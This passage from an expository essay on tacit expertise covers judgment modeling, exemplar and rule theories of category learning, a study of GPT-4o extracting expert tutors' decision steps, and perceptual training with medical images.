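- C is the correlation between the two leftovers, εₛ and εₑ. It is positive if the trader is picking up something valid that the sums miss, such as the melon's smell or an interaction between color and weight.

Let Rₑ = 0.80, Rₛ = 0.75, G = 0.90 and C = 0.20. The first term is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54 and the second is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.66 ≈ 0.08, so the trader's achievement is about 0.62.

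The weighted sum fitted to the trader's ratings can be used in place of the trader. It applies the trader's weights with perfect consistency, but it loses whatever the trader was picking up beyond the listed cues. Its achievement is G × Rₑ, or 0.72, which is higher than the trader's, even though nobody used sugar measurements to build it. With the other values unchanged, the trader would do better only if C were above about 0.45.

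The same method can give a rough measure of how much of the skill the formula captures. Suppose the trader rates the same melons again after forgetting the first ratings, and the two sets correlate at 0.81. If the trader's slips are random, about 81% of the variation in the ratings is repeatable. The formula reproduces Rₛ², or about 56% of the variation. It therefore accounts for roughly 69% of the repeatable variation (0.56 / 0.81) and misses the other 31%. The articulability gap in human preferences, discussed later with language models, is a related comparison between what examples and written criteria capture.

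### Why the copy often beats the expert

The same thing happened when Lewis Goldberg built formulas to imitate the judgments of 29 clinicians. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used personality-test profiles from 861 patients. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

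The gain was consistent but small, and neither clinicians nor formulas were very accurate. A formula fitted to the diagnoses could reach 0.46. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings gave 0.35, which was better than the typical formula, and replacing that average with a formula lowered the figure slightly to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random errors that a formula would remove.

Simple sums of test scores predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, even though the clinicians' profession thought the skill was too complex for a simple sum to capture. According to the lore about the test, psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in their overall pattern, which a sum of separate scores should miss. An expert's belief that a judgment is complex is therefore not a good reason to skip the simple formula.

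The exact weights may not matter much either. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that an admissions committee's judgments of graduate applicants correlated 0.19 with later faculty ratings of the students, while an equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and a measure of college selectivity correlated 0.48. So a list of cues can be quite useful if someone can measure each cue and knows whether it raises or lowers the prediction. For a beginner looking at an X-ray, though, measuring the cue is often the difficult part.

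Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that modeling a judge improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with nearly 320,000 judgments. The judges' average achievement was 0.55, and their models' was an estimated 0.64, calculated from the lens model equation. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only new cases can really test a model. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier pooled analyses did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, so the averages should be treated as approximate.

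A formula can predict an expert's answers without describing how the expert reaches them. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule that combined an object's size, shape and color in a way that no simple sum could express. One participant's answers eventually correlated 0.84 with the correct ones. A simple sum fitted to those answers scored 0.89, despite having the wrong form. Students taught that sum as "the rule" would do well on average but make predictable mistakes wherever the cues interact.

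### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected the profiles Goldberg used, had already described the best-known limit of such formulas. A formula might predict from a professor's age, field and personality that he will very probably go to the movies tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

A broken leg is a valid cue that is missing from the list. In the lens model, noticing such a cue raises an expert's C. But these events are so rare that they hardly affect C or any other average. A formula can therefore beat an expert over a thousand cases and still be badly wrong in the few where an unusual fact decides the outcome. Rare bead types pose a similar problem for the rule about round and pointy beads.

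Goldberg's clinicians had little chance to notice relevant facts that the formula missed, since they saw only the test profiles that supplied its 11 scores. Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that experts have more to add when they can look for themselves. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues, compared with 0.03 where researchers supplied the values. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Models also had a smaller advantage over experienced judges and over judges who found their own cues. Tacit skill would raise C, but C can also be positive simply because the researchers left out an obvious cue.

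It is better to ask experts to write down the fact that justifies each exception to the formula than to let them overrule it whenever they like, which would bring back the inconsistency it removed. If the exceptions turn out to be right, the facts behind them can be added to the next version of the formula.

### Having a language model write the rule

Someone has to list and measure the cues before a formula can use them, which is difficult when the expert's judgment takes the form of writing or conversation. A large language model, a neural network trained on text, can instead find the pattern in what experts did and describe it in words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

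Cho and colleagues used real online conversations in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho's team gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' decision steps.

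They then recruited people who had never tutored math and assigned them to one of five conditions. Each person saw three worked examples and wrote replies to five mistakes from conversations GPT-4o had not used. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap below is the average of the two scores for the expert's reply minus the average for the novice's.

| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap behind experts |
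|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| The experts' own account | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps reduced the gap by about half a point more than the experts' account did, a statistically significant difference. Without access to the conversations, GPT-4o produced steps that were no better than the experts' account, so the examples of expert behavior evidently helped.

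It is less clear that the contribution was tacit knowledge. The advantage over the experts' account came from caring (0.82 points), and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of the replies in that condition opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% when GPT-4o had written its steps without the conversations. The experts' account mentioned encouragement only as one option in two long menus. Novices may have found a direct instruction easier to follow than a classification scheme. In that case, the experts knew about encouragement, but nobody had put it in a usable form.

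In a companion experiment, GPT-4o itself wrote the replies. Its overall scores did not differ significantly whether it used general tutoring tips from two university websites or the steps extracted from expert conversations. The extracted steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness but no higher on caring. This is the study's best evidence that the conversations yielded something specific to teaching math.

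The scores are GPT-4o's opinions of the replies. No child read the novices' replies, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have learned more math. When Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies, the rank correlation between the tutors' ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The results held up when another company's model did the scoring, and the companion experiment gave similar results with two newer models. An older, weaker model failed to extract steps that helped, so the method depends on the model's ability.

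### A procedure for a new skill

To find out how much of chick sexing it could write down, a hatchery would need to do more than repeat the 1987 experiment. The following steps would suit most skills that involve sorting cases.

1. Interview several experts about particular cases, with the cases in front of them. General questions invite general answers. Pairs that look alike and belong to different categories are especially useful, because the expert has to find something that separates them. Write down casual descriptions such as "pointy", even if the expert doesn't regard them as a rule.

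2. Have each expert mark where they look, as Carlson did. Experts who can't name a feature may still be able to circle it. Then alter or cover the marked area and see whether their answers change.

3. Fit a cue model. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the basic method, which is to regress the expert's judgments on the information the expert used. Include some cases twice to measure the expert's consistency. Look closely at the cases where the expert reliably disagrees with the model, and ask about those again, because they are the likeliest place to find a missing cue or a broken leg.

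4. Turn the result into instructions that a beginner can carry out, starting with where to look. A language model can produce a draft from records of the experts' decisions, but the experts should check it and the draft should compete against ordinary advice on the subject.

5. Test the instructions on new cases that played no part in writing them. For the hatchery, this means live chicks in their natural proportions, with the sex confirmed later by dissection or by raising the birds. One group of novices should get the instructions, another should spend the same time on labeled examples, and a third should get both. The professionals should sort the same birds. If novices with the instructions match the professionals on common types and fail on rare ones, the hatchery knows which birds to put in its training set.

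## How a learner gets from labeled examples to new cases

Suppose the hatchery has put together its training set of rare chicks. A trainee who studies every bird in it will still have to label new birds that match none of them as male or female. The labels in the training set don't determine those answers, because many different rules f give the right answer for x₁ to xₙ but disagree about other birds. The trainee's answer for a new bird therefore depends on what they retained from the old ones.

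Psychologists have proposed that learners retain an average of each category, the examples themselves, a boundary between the categories, or a rule. Any of these can explain good performance on new instances, but their predictions differ more for cases unlike the labeled examples.

### Storing an average

In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made each set of dot patterns by shifting the dots of an original pattern, the prototype. They taught people to sort the distorted patterns without showing them the prototypes. According to the experiment's abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, people then classified the unseen prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same category. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) describes later studies in which people classified prototypes they had never seen almost as quickly and accurately as the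 patterns they had trained on. After several days, their accuracy had fallen more on the training patterns than on the prototypes.

The natural explanation is that learners average the examples of each category and compare new cases with the averages. Suppose cases differ in only one measurement, with the A examples at 1 and 2 and the B examples at 4 and 5. The learner stores the averages, 1.5 and 4.5, and assigns each new case to the category with the nearer average, so a case at 8 goes to B.

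Posner and Keele also found that people who had memorized patterns that varied more were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. An average alone doesn't explain this, because a tightly bunched set of examples and a widely spread one can have the same average.

### Storing the examples

Medin and Schaffer showed that a learner who never computes an average could produce the same results. In their context model, a person judges a new case by how similar it is to remembered cases from each category. A prototype is close to many of the remembered cases, so its total similarity to them is higher than that of an outlying new pattern. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model extended this to measurements that vary continuously.

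The model first computes the distance d between the new case x and each stored example xⱼ, adding up the differences on every feature m:

d(x, xⱼ) = Σ wₘ |xₘ − xⱼₘ|

Each weight wₘ stands for how much attention the learner pays to that feature. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, xⱼ) = exp(−c · d(x, xⱼ))

A larger c makes similarity fall faster. Finally, the probability of choosing a category is its share of the summed similarity. If S_A is the sum of the similarities between x and all the A examples, and S_B is the same for B, then

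P(B) = S_B / (S_A + S_B)

Because distances add up inside the exponent, similarities multiply across features, and one large mismatch can outweigh many matches. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a person in most respects but is never classified as one. Multiplying also makes a close match and a distant one count for more together than two middling ones. If each mismatched feature halves the similarity, a stored case that differs on one feature and another that differs on three contribute 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for two cases that each differ on two features. This would suit a chick sexer who has to recognize dozens of rare bead types, since the sexer can classify a new bird from a single remembered one that looks very much like it.

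### Confidence on a case far from training

With the same four examples, c = 1, and full attention to the one measurement, the model gives these results for new cases at 5, where one of the B examples lies, and at 8.

| New case | Similarity to A examples | Similarity to B examples | Summed similarity | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 5 | e⁻⁴ + e⁻³ ≈ 0.068 | e⁻¹ + e⁰ ≈ 1.368 | 1.44 | .953 |
| At 8 | e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.003 | e⁻⁴ + e⁻³ ≈ 0.068 | 0.07 | .953 |

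Moving from 5 to 8 adds 3 to every distance, which multiplies every similarity by e⁻³, or about 0.05. This factor cancels when the model computes the share, so P(B) is the same at 8 as at 5, and would be the same at 80. A prototype model with the same similarity formula also gives .953 at both points. The summed similarity is about 20 times smaller at 8 than at 5, so it shows that the case is unfamiliar, but the confidence of the answer does not.

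Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, proposes that people also use the summed similarity to judge whether they have seen a case before. He tested this on an earlier experiment in which people learned to assign descriptions of people to two clubs by age, education and marital status. They classified the most typical member of each club more confidently than any other description, although neither had appeared during learning. But they were surer of having seen the descriptions that had appeared often. Other researchers had taken this difference as a sign that people store something abstract as well as the examples. Nosofsky's model reproduced both results using stored examples alone. For one club, it gave the most typical member a .865 probability of belonging and a summed similarity of 5.5, compared with .780 and 14.9 for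 the often-seen members.

In another experiment that he reanalyzed, people learned dot-pattern categories with 4, 8 or 12 training patterns. They classified training patterns from the largest category more accurately than those from the smallest (90% against 85%), but were worse at identifying which one of three patterns they had seen before (43% against 58%). The model predicts both trends because more examples give a trained pattern more support from its own category but also make unseen patterns look familiar.

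Summed similarity can fail to warn a learner that a case is unfamiliar, because it depends on the attention weights. If the learner gives no weight to a feature, a case that is new only in that feature will seem perfectly familiar. For example, a trader who judges melons only by heaviness and sound would not notice that a melon was an unheard-of color.

Adding a small constant to each category's summed similarity can also make the model's confidence fall with distance. With a constant of 0.05, P(B) is .923 at 5 and .689 at 8, and it approaches .5 farther out. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) tested such a constant in a prototype model. After accounting for the extra parameter, they found that the model almost always fit people's answers worse with the constant than without it. However, their new cases came from thinly covered parts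 of the training range, so the result is weak evidence about cases far outside it.

### Drawing a boundary or finding a rule

A learner might instead keep only the dividing line between the categories, which in this example would lie at 3. People perceive a measurement slightly differently each time, so a case near the line sometimes seems to fall on the wrong side. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a case at 5 is two standard deviations from the line and gets a B response 97.7% of the time. A case at 8 gets one more than 99.9999% of the time. The boundary account predicts that people classify cases more consistently the farther the cases are from the line, even when they are also farther from every example people have seen.

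A rule such as "anything above 3 is B" can divide the cases at the same place, but it can also describe a relation that holds far beyond the examples. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes experiments in which people who seem to have learned that one category is darker than the other are most accurate on the darkest and lightest cases, which are the least like the training cases. But more than one rule can fit the same examples. "B lies between 4 and 5" fits the four examples as well as "anything above 3 is B" does, yet it puts a case at 8 in neither category. A learner who picked the wrong rule wouldn't notice until an unfamiliar case exposed the mistake.

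Predictions based on stored examples and on rules differ more when there is an exception. If an A example is added at 9, the similarity of the case at 8 to the A examples rises to about 0.371, nearly all of it from the exception. Its similarity to the B examples is still 0.068, so the context model gives A a probability of .845. Someone who has learned "above 3 is B, except that one at 9" will answer B. *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reports an experiment of this type in which people extended the rule even to new cases that most resembled a known exception. A model that combined a rule with stored examples fit their answers better than a model with stored examples alone.

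People also differ in whether they tend to learn rules or rely on examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes a study in which participants learned to predict one number from another. The correct relation was V-shaped, but the training examples all came from near the bottom of the V. Everyone did well on new values within that range. Beyond it, some people continued the V upward, while others gave answers no higher than those they had seen. Herzog and Goldwater then gave people five such tasks and found that individuals tended to favor either rules or examples across tasks, and that this tendency was unrelated to working memory. In related studies of university courses, rule learners and example learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had seen, but rule learners did better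 when they had to apply it to something new. These tendencies can change, since prompts to compare examples can help people find a rule.

### One learning system or two

If people sometimes use rules and sometimes rely on similarity, they may have a separate brain system for each. The best-known theory of this kind is COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), which Ashby and Valentin (2017) describe in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*. A verbal system tries out a simple rule, holds it in working memory, and replaces it if feedback shows it fails. A slower, implicit system gradually links regions of perceptual space to responses. It depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where a burst of dopamine after a correct answer strengthens recently active connections. Both systems learn at the same time, but the verbal system controls the response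 as long as its rules work.

Experiments on COVIS usually compare two tasks, in which people typically sort discs filled with dark and light bars that vary in width and tilt. In the rule-based task, narrow bars mean A and wide bars mean B, and tilt is irrelevant. The information-integration task rotates the categories by 45 degrees, which makes the boundary diagonal. People must then combine width and tilt, which have no common unit, and no simple sentence describes the answer. The theory matters for tacit skill because Ashby and Valentin class finding tumors in X-rays as an information-integration task. If they are right, practice with labels trains a system that needs prompt feedback. *Categorization* adds that what this system learns should stay tied to the training cases, and experiments check that prediction by moving the test cases to a new region of the stimulus space.

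Much of the evidence comes from changes that disrupt one task more than the other. Ashby and Valentin report that delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds or more impairs information-integration learning, while a 10-second delay has no effect on rule-based learning. In their account, the brain's trace of the stimulus has faded by the time the dopamine arrives, whereas the verbal system can keep its rule in working memory.

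Critics such as Ben Newell and John Dunn think one system could produce many of these results. One objection is that a change such as a delay could weaken learning equally in two tasks but visibly lower accuracy only on the harder one. Accuracy may barely move on an easy task that people have nearly mastered. In 2012 Dunn, Newell and Michael Kalish reproduced the effect of delay when people waited in front of an image similar to the ones being sorted, but not when the screen showed a fixed, less similar pattern. Ashby and Valentin cite their paper as evidence for the effect.

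Ashby and Valentin answer the difficulty objection with evidence from pigeons. If the diagonal task were inherently harder, it should be harder for pigeons too, but pigeons learned both tasks at the same rate. Macaques and capuchins learned the rule-based task faster, as humans do. This is good evidence that the diagonal categories are not harder for every learner. It doesn't establish that humans have two systems, because selective attention might explain the difference. A learner who can ignore tilt can separate the rule-based categories by giving all the weight to width, but attending to one dimension alone can't separate the diagonal ones. A context model with adjustable weights would therefore learn the rule-based task more easily, without any verbal system. Ashby and Valentin suggest attention as a possible reason for the monkeys' results.

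Researchers have also argued about which tasks to compare. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment that had seemed to favor COVIS, in which people got feedback in batches after every six trials. Final accuracy on the information-integration task was 71% with batched feedback and 82% with immediate feedback, compared with 84% and 85% on the rule-based task. These averages exclude people who failed to learn, including 8 of the 24 who got batched feedback on the information-integration task.

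But that rule-based task involved only one feature. Mike Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky had added a two-feature rule of the form "A only if the line is both long and steep". People can easily put this rule into words, so COVIS predicts that batched feedback should not harm learning it, but batching harmed it as much as information-integration learning. Edmunds and colleagues got the same result with lines. When they used the original experiment's rectangles of dots, batching harmed information-integration learning more than learning of the two-feature rule. Neither side can easily explain both results.

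Another difficulty is knowing which strategy participants are using. Donkin and colleagues taught 62 students to sort lines into four categories with diagonal boundaries, then mixed in 125 new lines without telling them whether their answers were right. They compared each student's answers with 27 models of possible strategies. Thirty students (48%) were clearly combining length and tilt, 18 were clearly using rules that treated each feature separately, and 14 could have been doing either. The usual method, which considers only a few models and no new lines, would have put 55 students (89%) in the combining group. Training scores would not have revealed the rule users, who averaged 76% correct, compared with 79% for the combining group. Edmunds, Wills and Milton, in *Structure-based dissociations provide agnostic evidence to the multiple systems debate*, add that the usual method tends to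 find whichever strategy suits the task, regardless of what people did. If so, many experiments presented as measuring the slow system may have measured people using rules.

Donkin and colleagues' results also challenge the critics' view that people always compare new cases with stored examples, because some students' answers followed rules so closely that no similarity model could match them. There is therefore strong evidence that people use different strategies, but much weaker evidence that these strategies belong to two systems with the properties COVIS describes.

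Inferring a learner's strategy from whether anyone can name the feature is also risky. In *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization are acquired on-the-fly during category learning*, Soto and Ashby (2019) asked people to sort blends of unfamiliar faces, which differ in ways that have no name. When the faces also began to vary in a new, irrelevant way, people without long practice generalized about as well as others did when sorting faces by gender. Soto and Ashby had expected them to generalize poorly. A category that nobody can describe may still have a single underlying dimension that learners pick up quickly.

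### Artificial grammars and unconscious learning

COVIS treats some learning as implicit, and the best-known experiments on implicit learning use strings of letters. In 1967 Arthur Reber wrote an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters may follow which. A toy version might require every string to begin with T, continue with any number of P's, and end in either V or XS. TPPV and TXS would then be grammatical, and TXP would not. Reber asked people to memorize grammatical strings without telling them about the rules. He then told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings did too. They judged about 79% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, but they could not state the grammar. Unlike hatchery trainees, they had seen examples of only one category.

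Reber concluded that people had unconsciously learned the grammar's abstract structure. Researchers have since disputed both what people learned and whether they were aware of it. People could have judged a new string by its resemblance to particular strings they remembered, as in the context model. They could also have learned which short fragments were common, for example that PP is common and XP is not, without learning any grammar. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau had some people study only pairs of letters taken from the strings. Once the researchers excluded test strings that began with a wrong letter, these people did about as well as others who had studied whole strings.

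People can report some of this knowledge if asked in the right way. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks accounted for their judgments. Reber and colleagues answered that people might mark a spot on a vague hunch, without having known beforehand what was wrong with it. Reber had also found that some of the learning carried over when he replaced all the letters but kept the grammar. Neither memory for particular letter pairs nor simple resemblance explains this, but a learner could still notice that MXVVVM and BDCCCB have the same pattern of repeats.

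Other researchers asked people how sure they were, and found that people did better than chance even on judgments they described as guesses. This is some evidence of unconscious knowledge, but cautious people may say "guess" when they have a little confidence. So people in these experiments learned more than they volunteered, and their answers to an open question such as "what were the rules?" understate what they could report. Dulany's participants could point to the informative letters, much as Heimer Carlson could circle the informative part of a chick's bead.

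### What a neural network does with labels

A neural network that learns from labels is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers, also known as weights. For each training example, the network computes a probability for every label, and the training procedure changes all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct one. After many repetitions, the earlier layers turn a case x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer combines these into a score. With two categories, the usual formula is

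P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w · h(x) + b

The last layer therefore draws a boundary at z = 0, as in the boundary account. Suppose the only feature is the measurement x and z = 1.5(x − 3), which puts the boundary at 3. P(B) is then .953 at 5, the same as in the context model, but it rises to .9994 at 8, even though that case is less familiar. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, the confidence of a common type of network approaches 100% as inputs move away from its training data in almost any direction.

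Networks can also memorize individual examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce nearly all of the labels, although there was no concept to learn. The information is spread across a network's weights rather than stored as a list of pictures.

The similarity accounts remain useful for studying networks. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* measures distances in the space of networks' features, then applies prototype and exemplar models to predict how people classify photographs. Engineers can also use h(x) to compute a new case's summed similarity to the training set. A low sum is a sign that the case is unlike the training examples, which the network's ordinary output does not show.

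That warning is only as reliable as the features it is based on. People in the laboratory tasks already saw width and tilt as separate properties. A network that starts from scratch has to learn its features from the labels, and it can fit those labels without using the features that experts rely on. It may depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in training, and h(x) may leave out the property that makes a new case unfamiliar. A network this simple also has no counterpart to the verbal system in COVIS, so it cannot try the rule "males have round beads", find that it fails on a rare type, and set it aside for that bird alone.

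## Choosing the examples and the feedback

A hatchery can choose which birds its trainees practice on, in what order, and what feedback they get after each answer, but it can't choose whether they store averages, individual birds or a rule. Many experiments on these choices use medical images, because novices find them hard and a later operation or biopsy has often confirmed the right answer. The learners are people, so the results are a poor guide to training a neural network, and one result is the opposite of what networks usually show.

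### How many examples

In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Weijia Chen and colleagues taught students with no medical background to recognize broken hips in X-rays. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, so the students trained on outcome labels. The students judged one image at a time. After a mistake, they saw the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture. Six groups of 22 to 25 students practiced on between 200 and 1,280 images, then judged new ones without feedback.

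Students who took a test before training scored 55.9%, not much better than chance. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of practice. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023) puts the students' average at about 90% after two sessions, compared with 94% for experts. Sha and colleagues attribute the 90% to the five best students, so the average may have been lower. Chen and colleagues found that the average student never caught up with the radiologists, but the five best in the group with the most practice did. They estimated that students this able would need 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes.

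That estimate compares the best fifth of the students with the average of five radiologists, which favors the students. Chen and colleagues reply that hospitals select radiologists on merit, so the best students are the fairer comparison. Deciding whether a hip is broken is also a small part of reading X-rays professionally.

Marris and colleagues chose a harder task, grading fatty liver disease from 1 to 7 in ultrasound images. No objective measure of severity was available, so they used the average grade from five experts as the consensus label for each of 505 livers. The researchers dropped every liver that any expert had graded more than one point away from the average, leaving 386. Ninety novices read a short introduction to the relevant features, saw four examples, and graded 400 livers over four sessions, seeing the correct grade after each answer. The course took about an hour in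 total.

The novices' average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade, to about 1.2. Marris and colleagues compared each expert's grades with the average of the other four and found an error of 0.75, which includes the disputed livers. The training therefore closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between the novices and the experts.

Most of the improvement came early. The average error over the last 20 livers of each of the four sessions was 1.36, 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07, and the differences among the last three sessions were not statistically significant. The novices may still not have reached their limit, since chick sexers reached 95% accuracy within a few months but took more than three years to reach their best.

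### Thousands of labels, and images with no visible lesion

The novices in both studies had some help beyond the labels. Raat and colleagues came closer to training with labels alone when they taught novices the half-second mammogram task, on which radiologists do better than chance. In each of nine sessions, a novice rated 720 mammograms of single breasts. After each rating, the screen showed only whether the answer was right and whether the image was normal or abnormal.

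Three-fifths of the training images were abnormal. Half of these showed an obvious or subtle lesion. The other half showed no visible lesion and came either from the breast opposite a cancer or from a breast that developed a visible cancer one to six years later. The fifteen people who finished the course took the same test before training, straight after it, and 7 to 10 days later. In each test, they rated 200 images that were not in the training set and received no feedback.

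The table shows the average d′ over obvious, subtle and lesion-free abnormal images. The "learners" are the nine people whose scores tended to rise over the nine sessions. The figures for the other six people can be calculated from the rest.

| | Before | After | 7–10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Nine learners | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Other six | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

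Twelve of the 15 people improved, but the improvement was statistically significant only among the learners, the people selected because they had improved during training. To check whether this selection alone could explain the learners' improvement on the test, Raat and colleagues simulated people who answered at random and sorted them in the same way. The simulated learners did not improve. However, the simulation did not include day-to-day variation in performance. The second test came right after the ninth session, so someone who was unusually alert that day could have counted as a learner and also done well on the test. The learners also started lower than the others, which left them more room to improve.

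On the lesion-free images, the learners reached a d′ of 0.57 after training. Radiologists scored a similar 0.59 on the breast opposite a cancer, but Raat and colleagues' set also included the earlier images, on which radiologists in another study scored only 0.21. The learners were already better than chance on the lesion-free images before training, so not all of the 0.57 was due to training.

The learners did much less well on images with visible lesions. For their overall average to be 0.43, they must have averaged about 0.36 on the obvious and subtle lesions, where radiologists score between 0.88 and 1.14. Raat and colleagues report that visible lesions produced the highest scores. If the learners followed that pattern, they can only have done so on the obvious lesions, and they must have been close to chance on the subtle ones.

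After about a week without mammograms, the learners had lost most of their gain. Raat and colleagues take this as a sign that training had tuned the learners' perception, because the learners would have remembered a simple strategy. The learners may instead have learned little that lasts and done better on the second test only because they were warmed up. In both cases, a hospital that trained people this way would have to keep them in practice.

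Raat and colleagues also ran the test images through a neural network that another team had published in 2019 for finding breast cancer. Its AUC was 0.84 for obvious lesions, 0.70 for subtle ones, and 0.505, or chance, for lesion-free images. They conclude that networks don't yet match human perception on these images, but they also report that a second version of the network, which also examined small patches of the image, reached 0.68 on the lesion-free images. The learners' d′ of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, assuming normal distributions with equal variance. The novices also had an advantage, because they had learned over nine sessions that images with no visible lesion could count as abnormal, while the network was built to find abnormalities in the breast shown. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on the same labels.

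### Which examples, and how varied

Chen and colleagues expected students to learn fastest from difficult images, because neural networks generally learn faster from difficult examples. They trained one group of students only on 62 images that earlier students had often misjudged, showing each image four times. On the final test, this group did worse than students who had seen 200 ordinary images once each, even though it had practiced more. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the difficult set being unlike the images on the test. But the difficult set was also less than a third the size of the ordinary one, so the lack of variety may have contributed.

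In another of their comparisons, two groups had the same amount of practice, but one saw 320 images twice and the other saw 640 images once. The groups were equally accurate afterward, so a teacher who already has several hundred images can apparently reuse them without loss. This matters when each new image takes an expert's time. Across the hip-fracture study, the groups with more images generally did better, but most of them also had more practice. Sha and colleagues read the study as evidence that a more varied training set helps people judge new images, but the comparison with equal practice doesn't support that.

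Other research supports variety more strongly. Posner and Keele's participants classified badly distorted dot patterns better if they had trained on more varied ones. In a 2022 review, Limor Raviv and colleagues distinguish several meanings of variety, including the number of examples, how much they differ, and how the teacher orders them. They conclude that variety often slows learning at first but improves performance on new cases later. A teacher who compares two training sets by how quickly people learn them may therefore choose the worse one. Even a large set can lack variety, as when a collection of thousands of skin photographs contains almost no dark skin.

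Chen and colleagues recommend that training sets contain each type of case about as often as it occurs in practice. This would leave a hatchery trainee with very few chances to study rare beads. But showing rare cases more often also has a drawback, because people learn from the training set how often to expect each category. Raat and colleagues' novices, who trained on a set in which 60% of the images were abnormal, became much readier to call any image abnormal. Their bias moved from −0.04 to −0.36, on a scale where 0 means no bias and negative numbers mean a readiness to say "abnormal". Raat and colleagues suggest that the novices were trying not to miss cancers, but saying "abnormal" more often also made sense when most of the images were abnormal. In real screening, where cancers are rare, the habit would produce many false alarms.

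A hatchery could start training with more rare birds than usual, so that trainees learn what they look like, and finish with birds in their natural proportions, so that trainees learn how rarely to expect them. None of these studies tested that combination.

Normal examples also deserve attention. DiGirolamo and colleagues trained 20 students to classify slides of skin tissue, then flashed slides for half a second and asked whether each was normal. When students said they knew the answer, the most accurate were those who had needed the fewest normal slides to learn the normal category. The number of abnormal slides they had needed was unrelated to their accuracy. The sample was small, and the result may only mean that some people learn faster than others. It also fits an older theory that experts notice an abnormality by comparing the image with a mental template of a normal one. If that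 theory is right, teachers should make sure learners can recognize a normal case before spending much time on rare diseases.

### In what order

A teacher can show all the examples of one category before moving on to the next (blocking) or mix the categories together (interleaving). *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) pooled 238 results from 59 studies and found that interleaving improved performance by 0.42 standard deviations on average. This means the average person who studied mixed categories would do better than about 66% of those who studied them in blocks. The advantage was largest, at 0.67 standard deviations, when people learned to recognize painters' styles.

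Mixing probably helps because it puts different categories next to each other, which makes it easier for learners to notice how they differ. Blocking helps them notice what members of one category share, so it can work better when the categories are easy to tell apart. Learners who can choose their own order tend to prefer blocking even for categories they confuse, so their preference is a poor guide to which order works better.

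Interleaving also requires deciding how soon each category should come back. *Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) argues that the best moment is when the learner can still answer correctly, but only with some effort. That moment differs between learners and between categories, so no fixed schedule can match it. The paper describes software called perceptual and adaptive learning modules, which estimates the moment from each learner's accuracy and speed.

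After every answer, the software gives each category a priority score and chooses the next example from the category with the highest score. A wrong answer raises the score sharply, so the category returns soon, with a different example. A correct but slow answer brings it back after a moderate delay, and a correct and fast one after a long delay. The score also rises with the number of trials since the category last appeared. Once the learner has classified several examples of a category in a row (usually three) correctly and quickly enough, the software drops that category.

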